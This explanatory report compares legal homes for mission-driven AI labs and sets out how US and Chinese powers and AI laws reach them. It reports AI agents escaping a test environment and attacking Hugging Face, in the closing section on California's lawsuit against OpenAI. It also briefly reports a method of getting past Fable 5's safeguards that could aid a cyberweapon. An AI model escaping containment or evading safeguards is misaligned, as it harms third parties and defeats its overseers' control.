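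The community interest company (CIC) falls between a charity and an ordinary business. It may have shareholders, but an "asset lock" prevents it from giving its assets away except to a similar body or for the community's benefit. Total dividends to ordinary investors may not exceed 35% of distributable profits, and if the company closes, shareholders get back only what they paid for their shares. A special regulator must approve any change of purpose, can remove directors and can sue in the company's name. A CIC can become a charity, but it cannot become an ordinary company.

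On paper, the UK's community interest company (CIC) has one of the strongest mission locks available to a company with shareholders, and it would have stopped xAI from quietly dropping its public benefit status. But a company can qualify as a CIC if a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community, and by law the regulator should intervene only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. The limits on investors' returns would also deter most venture capital investors. A lab could use a CIC for a small research or testing arm, but is unlikely to raise enough money through one to train a leading model.

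### DeepMind's failed attempt

DeepMind, a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, spent years seeking more independence. Its leaders argued that no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. In Britain, a company limited by guarantee would be one such structure. Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

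Several legal forms in England would have suited DeepMind, but it could not adopt any of them without its owner's consent, because a sole shareholder holds every vote and can replace the directors. DeepMind also depended on Google's money. In 2019 another company in the group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. In its 2023 accounts, DeepMind described its business as providing research and development to other group companies. Its stated mission was still to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, but it had no independent owner or customer who could help it resist the group.

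Before the sale, when DeepMind's bargaining power was greatest, its founders and early investors could have given a charity or foundation a special share with a veto over changes to the mission. Google might then have paid less or bought a different lab. Founders who sell first and negotiate afterwards rely on the buyer's goodwill, wherever the company is registered.

### LawZero and the Canadian non-profit

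The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio avoided that problem by starting with a non-profit. In June 2025 he launched LawZero in Montreal to develop "Scientist AI", a system that would answer questions and monitor other AI systems instead of pursuing goals of its own. LawZero (2025) said it had chosen a non-profit structure to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Canada was a natural choice because Bengio has long worked in Montreal, and Mila, the AI institute he founded there, incubated the project.

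Canadian law alone gives a mission only modest protection. Under the federal Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act, members elect the directors and can change the stated purpose with two thirds of the votes cast, unless the articles require a larger majority. If the directors are the only members, as in many small non-profits, the same few people control both decisions. Members and directors can ask a court for permission to sue on the corporation's behalf, and a judge may let other suitable people do so too. The corporation can own a trading company. If it is also a registered charity, its purposes must remain charitable and the Canada Revenue Agency supervises it. Charitable foundations face stricter limits on business holdings than charities that do their own work.

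LawZero's safeguards are therefore largely its people and its funding. In *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*, LawZero lists a board of six, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, the investor Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put its total funding at more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million at launch.

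In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, several times what donors had given (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing infrastructure in Canada, which the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C will supply. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure AI was built "on Canadian terms".

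These aims are national, while LawZero's mission is global. The two may coincide for years. If they diverge, the non-profit form will stop either government from buying LawZero, but not from declining to renew its funding. The phrase "up to" also leaves room for payment in stages. Having two government funders gives LawZero some protection, because Germany could keep paying if Canada objected to a piece of research, or the reverse.

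LawZero shows that a safety lab can raise substantial sums without shareholders or an American domicile, but it is less clear that others could do the same. Few founders have Bengio's reputation, and LawZero aims to build a safer kind of system and a monitor for other models, not to serve hundreds of millions of customers. Its C$300 million would cover only a tiny part of what the largest commercial labs spend in a year.

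### The cost of a purpose that is hard to change

Legal protections against bad changes to a mission also make good changes harder. Suppose founders had set up a Swiss foundation in 2016 "to develop advanced AI and publish all of it openly", believing that openness was the best defence against a monopoly. Ten years later the lab's newest model can help an amateur attack a power grid, and the board wants to keep the weights private, but the charter requires it to publish them. The board could ask the authority to change the purpose, arguing that openness now has the opposite effect from the one the founders intended. That is a good argument under Article 86, but officials who normally deal with scholarships and museums would have to assess it while competitors released new models every few weeks.

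An ordinary Canadian non-profit could make the same change at one members' meeting, and could just as quickly drop a safety commitment that had become expensive. There is no reliable legal way to tell these cases apart, because in both the people in charge say that circumstances have changed.

Founders can reduce the conflict by putting the aim, such as making advanced AI safe for humanity, into the protected purpose and the means, such as publishing research, into internal rules that the board may amend. The purpose must still be specific enough to enforce, so it should also name a few lasting duties that a supervisor can check.

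Founders can also split the power to amend the purpose between two bodies. A Dutch stichting's articles could let the board propose a new purpose but require consent from an independent panel of AI researchers, who would understand the proposal better than a court. The panel would need rules for replacing its members and protection against pressure from the lab. Anthropic's Delaware purpose trust raises the same problems.

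The Danish foundation has the best record of controlling large companies with outside shareholders, which matters for a lab that expects to raise billions. The Dutch stichting gives founders more freedom to decide how the purpose may change. A Swiss foundation suits founders who worry more that their successors will change the purpose than that they have chosen the wrong one themselves. A British charity suits a research institute better than the parent of a commercial lab. Founders using the Canadian form need to write stronger protections into the articles than the statute provides.

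| Form | Who controls it | Who supervises its purpose | How the purpose can change | Who can sue or complain | May it own a trading company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss foundation | Its board | Federal or cantonal authority | Authority's decision under a strict test; founder may reserve a right usable after ten years | Beneficiaries, creditors, founder, donors, current and former board members | Yes, but managing it can endanger tax exemption |
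| Swiss association | Its members | No public body | Members' vote, with protection for dissenters | Members | Yes, in support of a non-commercial purpose |
| Dutch stichting | Its board | No regular supervisor; public prosecutor can investigate | As the articles allow; otherwise a court | Interested parties, public prosecutor | Yes |
| Danish enterprise foundation | Its board | Danish Business Authority | Board's proposal and authority's approval | Mainly the authority; outsiders can complain to it | Yes, this is its usual role |
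| Charity in England and Wales | Its trustees | Charity Commission | For a charitable company, 75% of members' votes and the Commission's consent | Attorney general; trustees and other interested people, usually with permission | Yes, with limits on risk and private gain |
| British company limited by guarantee, if not a charity | Its members and directors | No public body | 75% of members' votes, or more if the articles say so | Members, with a court's permission | Yes |
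| British community interest company | Its members or shareholders, and directors | CIC Regulator | 75% of members' votes and the regulator's approval | The regulator; members with a court's permission | Yes, and it may trade itself |
| Canadian not-for-profit corporation | Its members and directors | Canada Revenue Agency if it is a registered charity | Two thirds of members' votes, or more if the articles say so | Members, directors and others whom a court accepts | Yes, with tax limits for charities |

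## Does a home outside the United States and China keep those governments at a distance?

A foreign legal form does little to keep the American and Chinese governments at a distance unless the work moves abroad too, because most of the powers either government has used against AI companies depend on where the staff, chips and technology are, or on who ultimately controls the company. It can still protect a mission from the organisation's own directors and investors.

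### The case for distance

Governments can most easily enforce their demands on people and property inside their own borders. If a lab has its researchers in Montreal and its computers in Norway, US officials have little to seize and few people to punish when it ignores them. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the US government make companies fill its purchase orders before other customers'. The Pentagon threatened to use the law against Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of AI. The Pentagon would struggle to use it against a company with no people or assets in the United States.

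A home in a smaller country may also make an organisation more credible abroad. W3C, which only sets web standards, worried that incorporating in the United States would look like a retreat from its global commitment. A lab that asks foreign governments to rely on its models, or to let it test theirs, faces more suspicion. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (2026), Key warns that British companies building on American models would fall behind if Washington often cut off access.

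The United States and China are racing each other in AI. Both treat leadership in AI as a source of national strength, so either might press a cautious lab to move faster or accept military work. A government with no leading lab of its own has less reason to apply that pressure, though it may want such a lab.

People who discuss founding a safety lab on these grounds tend to suggest stable democracies such as Canada, Sweden, Japan or Australia. One variant would give the head office little real power and spread staff, data and code among independent branches, so that the organisation could survive if a government seized one of them. Even those who favour Canada concede that the country depends heavily on the United States.

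Policy papers usually propose a new public institution instead of a new registered office for an existing company. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes a lab that European governments and their partners would fund together. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, goes further and proposes giving a single international body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Such institutions would have their own staff and computers, and a treaty could give them immunity from some national laws, as CERN has in Switzerland. A company does not get any of this by registering in Geneva. Among working labs, LawZero in Montreal comes closest to such an institution because it receives public money from Canada and Germany.

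### The order that shut down Anthropic's strongest models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

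The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which is a shareholder in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities, and produced nothing that other public models could not produce.

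Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exporting technology with both civilian and military uses. It sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had often used them to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

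The order's legal basis was doubtful. Under the "deemed export" rule, American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it barred foreigners of every nationality. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

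Negotiation ended the episode sooner than a court could have. On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg (Fortune, 2026). Four days later Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both models, and access began to return on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic promised to hunt for security weaknesses and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work on standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026).

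A foreign domicile would not have spared Anthropic this order, because its staff, servers and models were in the United States. It might have made matters worse, because the regulations count any entity not incorporated in the United States as foreign. If Anthropic had been the American subsidiary of a Swiss foundation, it would have had to lock out its own parent along with everyone else. The hypothetical Zurich lab, a Swiss company with its researchers in San Francisco, would itself have counted as foreign under the rules governing its own model.

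The US government can also restrict a release without a formal order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. An organisation may agree to such a request to gain licences, contracts or goodwill, and a foreign lab that sells in America or buys American chips wants some of these too.

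### Austria's offer of a European home

Two days before Commerce dropped the restrictions, the Austrian government published a letter from its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, to the EU's technology commissioner. Pröll proposed that member states explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", and promised legal certainty, market access and capital. According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, he did not explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible.

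The shutdown cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. Pröll, however, presented it as Europe being cut off overnight, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, reported that Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. Europe's complaint is still fair, because the order targeted foreigners and American citizens lost access only as a side effect.

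An "establishment" in Europe could have been just a sales office in Vienna, which would have changed nothing. A European parent company would not have helped either, as long as the models remained on American servers. To avoid the order, Anthropic would have had to run the models in Europe with people who were free to work on them, and sending the weights there would itself have been an export. Commerce's letter ending the restrictions, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), shows that the licence requirement had covered any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". Anthropic therefore could not lawfully have moved the two models to Austria in June without US government permission. An organisation that wants its best model abroad has to build it there or move it before the US restricts its export.

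The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the plan unrealistic. It expects that the Trump administration would retaliate, describes Anthropic as a patriotic company, and argues that Europe first needs its own AI infrastructure. It also says Europe has some leverage, because American labs count on European revenue to pay for training and data centres. Anthropic seems to intend to stay in the United States. When members of the European Parliament later questioned the company, its representative said it would keep working with the US government towards a stable framework for customers abroad, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

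### The Pentagon's designation and two courts

The June order came while Anthropic was already fighting another part of the same government. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Abiri (2026) writes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that no American company had received that label before and that the government ordinarily reserves it for foreign adversaries.

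The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own contracts. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Lawfare says could extend to all federal contracts. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation on March 26, 2026, and ruled against it in August. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

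The government then argued that this victory had no bearing on the other case, because the two designations were separate actions under different statutes (filing summarised in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The military is still barred from using Claude, and defence contractors are barred from using it for Pentagon work (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

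These powers depend on who buys a product, so a lab's domicile barely affects them. Lawfare identified only one earlier public use, in September 2025, against Acronis, a backup software maker incorporated in Switzerland. A foreign domicile probably also makes a designation easier to defend. The majority in Washington accepted that a supplier's ability to influence its own models could be a security risk, and officials could make that argument more easily about a supplier that answers to a foreign regulator.

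A lab can avoid this power by not selling to the US military or its contractors. Once it has sold to them, it may not be able to withdraw. Abiri recounts that American forces used Claude during the strikes on Iran in March 2026, after the government had banned it, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove quickly.

### What triggers each American power

The table separates two ways of leaving the United States. An organisation can register abroad but keep working in America, or it can move its staff, computers and models abroad as well.

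| American power | What triggers it | If only the domicile is abroad | If the work is abroad too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on models and know-how | Technology that is in the United States or comes from there; sharing it with foreigners | Applies, and the organisation itself counts as foreign | Much weaker, but American technology remains covered |
| Licences for advanced chips | American chips, or chips made with American technology; the destination; where the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters | Applies, with a risk of losing exemptions for American firms | Applies |
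| November 2026 rule on remote chip access | A data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries | Depends on headquarters and parent | Depends on headquarters and parent |
| Demands for data | A provider under American jurisdiction that controls the data | Applies | Applies if an American cloud company holds the data |
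| Sanctions | American citizens, residents and companies; property in the United States; many dollar payments | The parent is no longer an American company, but its American staff and office must still comply | Affects its American suppliers and banks |
| Supply-chain designation | Selling to the US government or its contractors | Applies | Applies to the same sales |
| Defense Production Act | People, assets or business in the United States | Applies | Hard to enforce |

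The place of incorporation matters most for sanctions. A Delaware company must obey American sanctions even in its foreign offices, while a Swiss company with no American ties generally does not have to. This benefit is limited because so many suppliers are American. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press later reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court still depended on an American supplier, even though it is based in The Hague and was created by treaty.

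Data held by an American company raises a similar problem. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can make a provider under American jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Frankfurt. A lab can encrypt its stored files and keep the keys to itself. Protecting a model this way while it is running is harder, because the provider's chips have to process the weights.

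For a lab that trains large models, chips are the hardest dependence to escape. American companies design nearly all the best ones, and US export rules apply to them worldwide. Those rules also depend on more than where a company is registered. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's export bureau confirmed that a company needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it is located, if its parent is headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

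Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company could rent computing power on chips that it was not allowed to buy. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to an official opinion from 2009, which held that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. The US Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the gap with a rule that took effect that day. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

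Under the rule, anyone who supplies a data centre with advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by the standards of a leading lab. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the chips in data centres that work together, and that the rule also covers chips that their owner repurposes after delivery. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

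A mission-driven lab with no Chinese parent can still rent chips under this rule, though its cloud provider will want to know who owns or controls it. Another part of the rule may hurt the lab more. The bureau now requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that they will be diverted to China. Qualifying users with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, as long as the seller reports the transaction. A lab founded in Singapore to be independent of both the United States and China would therefore need a licence for chips in a data centre there, while a qualifying lab run from San Francisco would not.

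Founders cannot tell which countries will be next. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited chip exports to most of the world but exempted 18 close allies, including Canada and the Netherlands but not Switzerland or Austria. It would also have controlled some model weights, including weights that a company trained abroad on American chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of it, including the control on weights. For now, a model that a Swiss lab trains in Switzerland is mostly outside American export law, but another administration could bring back similar controls.

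### How China reached a company in Singapore

The founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, built the company in China and later tried to distance it from the country. In mid-2025 they moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismissed most of the remaining Chinese staff. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion.

In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese law on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In April the country's main planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

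Beijing relied on the Chinese origin of Manus's technology and the founders' presence in China, neither of which the new headquarters in Singapore could change. Singapore's law gave China no power over the company. China's export control law also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that supply controlled items to foreigners, much as the American rule on deemed exports covers staff. The Manus case therefore shows that leaving China late gives a company limited protection. It is much weaker evidence about a lab that has never had staff, code or investors in China, because Beijing would have little leverage over it.

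On October 16, 2026, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

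The Chinese draft would restrict access less than the American order of June 2026, which barred foreigners from even using a model, but it would be strict about relocation. A team in Beijing that wanted to take its unreleased model to Geneva and found a safety lab there might need a licence first. The draft exempts technology that its developers have already made public, so the team could avoid this problem by publishing the model before leaving, but then everyone else could have it too.

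### Did Switzerland protect RISC-V?

RISC-V International is a longer-running test. It moved its legal home out of the United States, as advocates of distance recommend, but still came under American pressure. It maintains an open standard for the basic instructions that a computer processor understands. Anyone may design a chip to this standard without paying for a licence, which appeals to Chinese companies that worry about losing access to Western designs.

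The organisation began in 2015 as a non-profit in Delaware. In November 2019 its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would be more comfortable if it were not incorporated in the United States. It became a Swiss association in March 2020. The organisation said it moved to reduce uncertainty about future restrictions, not to get around existing ones.

In 2023 several members of Congress asked the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V that might help China. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on the technology. In April 2024 the Commerce Department, which had not announced any restriction by then, told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks.

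Gallagher's proposal would have applied to American engineers and companies wherever the association was registered. It could have done RISC-V great damage, since much of the expertise behind it is American. The Swiss domicile would still have had some value, because the association could have carried on without the Americans, whereas a Delaware non-profit would itself have needed a licence to work with its Chinese members.

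RISC-V's best legal protection was its openness, which it already had when it was based in Delaware. American export rules generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain, and the association publishes its standard. An AI lab can claim similar treatment only if it publishes its weights, so a lab that keeps them secret because they could help someone build a weapon is more exposed to both governments than one that gives its models away.

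The association's move to Switzerland brought the credibility that Redmond wanted. Chinese and American companies kept working on the same standard through years of worsening relations between their countries. The move was easy, however, because the association had no large data centres to relocate and no secret model to export. A body that writes safety standards or publishes evaluations could expect much the same result from basing itself in Switzerland.

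### What an organisation may lose by leaving

A small host country has its own interests and cannot always resist pressure from a larger country. After lobbying by the US government, the Dutch government did not renew a licence that the country's chip equipment maker ASML needed in 2019 to ship its most advanced machines to China.

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, which has a Chinese owner, was caught between the United States and China. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid US trade restrictions. Within days of the minister's order, China stopped exports from Nexperia's factory there, and carmakers around the world began to run short of chips. The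 minister suspended the order in November. A leading AI lab would be at least as valuable to its host as Nexperia was, and founders should not assume that past neutrality would keep a government from intervening in a crisis.

Basing a lab outside both countries may also weaken its security. Foreign intelligence services will try to steal a leading lab's weights wherever it is. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, concluded that a lab would need help from a national security community to withstand the most capable states. The United States has more expertise of this kind than any likely neutral host. But a lab that accepts such help lets a government see how it works, which some founders want to avoid. Britain or Canada could offer a compromise, though both share intelligence closely with the United States.

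Founders who leave also lose influence over American policy. Anthropic ended the June restrictions in 18 days by negotiating with officials who had their own reasons to want a successful American company back at work. In its case against the Pentagon, it had written support from 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and employees of its main rivals. Few foreign companies could gather such broad support. The Zurich lab would probably have to ask the Swiss government to speak for it, and Swiss diplomats would weigh its problems against tariffs and everything else they wanted from Washington.

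The loss of constitutional protection is more definite. Anthropic won in San Francisco because the US Constitution forbids the government to punish a company for its speech. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no free speech rights under the Constitution, even when they work closely with an American organisation. A foreign lab's American subsidiary could sue over harm to the subsidiary itself, and the Zurich lab could argue that its San Francisco office gives it constitutional protection. A lab that had moved everything abroad would find it much harder to claim that protection.

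It is uncertain how much those rights protect a lab, since Anthropic won one case and lost the other, and the Pentagon's ban on Claude remained. But the founders of a lab like the hypothetical one in Zurich have reason to worry, because its staff and computers leave it subject to nearly every American power in the table, while its Swiss registration makes it foreign under the export rules and may weaken its position in court. To distance the lab from Washington, they would have to move the researchers and the computers, and even then they would need American chips.

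## Does domicile change which AI rules apply?

A developer's domicile has almost no effect on which AI laws apply to it. Whether the main statutes in Europe and the United States apply depends on where a developer offers its model and how much computing power it used in training. Older laws apply when a model harms or misleads people. Where the developer does its work matters more than its domicile, mainly for models it never releases.

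### What brings a developer under each law

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act in 2026, left that rule in place.

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if it took more than 10²³ operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train and can generate language, images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Offering a model in the EU as a download, through a cloud service or in a finished product counts as placing it on the market,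 even if it is free.

A developer that wants to avoid these rules has to deliberately keep its model out of the EU. PPC Land explains that if another company builds the model into a product, the original developer stays responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. For finished AI systems, the act also applies when only the output is used in the EU. A contractor in Brazil that ranks job applicants with AI and emails the results to a German employer can therefore come under the act.

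*California SB 53* (2025) sets a higher threshold, defining a "frontier developer" as any person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. Affiliates include any entity under common control, so a lab cannot get below the revenue threshold by putting its sales in a foreign affiliate.

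SB 53 does not limit its scope to developers that train or offer their models in California, so read literally, it would cover a Paris lab with no Californian customers. A court would probably require some connection to California, because Californian judges presume that the state's laws do not govern conduct wholly outside it, and the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere. Selling to Californians would be a much stronger connection than having a website they can visit.

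New York's RAISE Act is clearer about territory. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, it covers a frontier model only if the model is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A London lab whose frontier model has users in Manhattan would therefore be covered. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act close to SB 53 and made the state's financial regulator responsible for writing and enforcing detailed rules.

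| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the territory | Placing a model on the EU market | None stated; courts would probably require one | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York |
| Training threshold | About 10²³ operations; 10²⁵ for systemic risk | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million, with affiliates | $500 million, with affiliates |
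| Timing | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Role of domicile | Providers established outside the EU need a representative | None | None |

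### How can a regulator punish a company that isn't there?

*Article 54* (RGPD) requires a developer established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside the EU, by written mandate, before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative checks the model's technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Friedl (2025) points out that the EU's data protection law and several other EU laws already use such representatives.

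The EU AI Act requires a lab established in Delaware or Zurich, but not one established in Amsterdam, to appoint a representative in the EU. This is the clearest case of domicile changing a developer's duties under an AI law. The difference is small, because a company can appoint a law firm or its own Irish subsidiary, and the rest of the act applies equally to all three labs.

A representative gives the regulator someone to write to, but the act does not make that person pay the developer's fines. Courts generally don't collect another government's penalties unless a treaty requires it, so a developer with no property in the EU could refuse to pay. Data protection regulators have had this trouble with Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photos on the internet. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying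 with the first decision. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable.

Clearview had little business in Europe to lose. A developer that earns €2 billion a year there could lose that revenue, because the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw its model as well as fine it. If a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover came to €300 million, paying would cost much less than leaving. The Commission can also pressure European distributors and companies that have built products on the model, all of which have their own duties and assets within reach.

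None of this works well against a developer abroad that releases its weights for free and wants nothing from Europe. Regulators could ask hosting sites to remove the files, but people who had already downloaded them would still have copies.

An American state faces similar difficulties with a foreign lab. It can win a judgment in its own courts and seize money that local customers owe the lab, but a Swiss court is unlikely to enforce a Californian penalty. California does not have this problem with a Delaware or Nevada company whose offices are in San Francisco.

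### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His case did not rely on where the company is incorporated, and it did not rely mainly on any law written for AI. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

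California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to rights shared by the whole community. Bonta had already told developers in the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* that the Unfair Competition Law was deliberately broad, and that they could be liable under older laws if they used AI negligently.

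The complaint concerns OpenAI's conduct before any sale. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during experiments, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that the company misled the public about how carefully it ran such tests. OpenAI told his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

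OpenAI disputes the case. A spokesperson said the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major lab had found, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Much of this complaint would have been hard to bring under SB 53. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and it defines a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing made public about the Hugging Face attack comes close to either threshold. SB 53 does forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but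 Bonta can ask for more under the older laws. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted a million misled customers as a million violations, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

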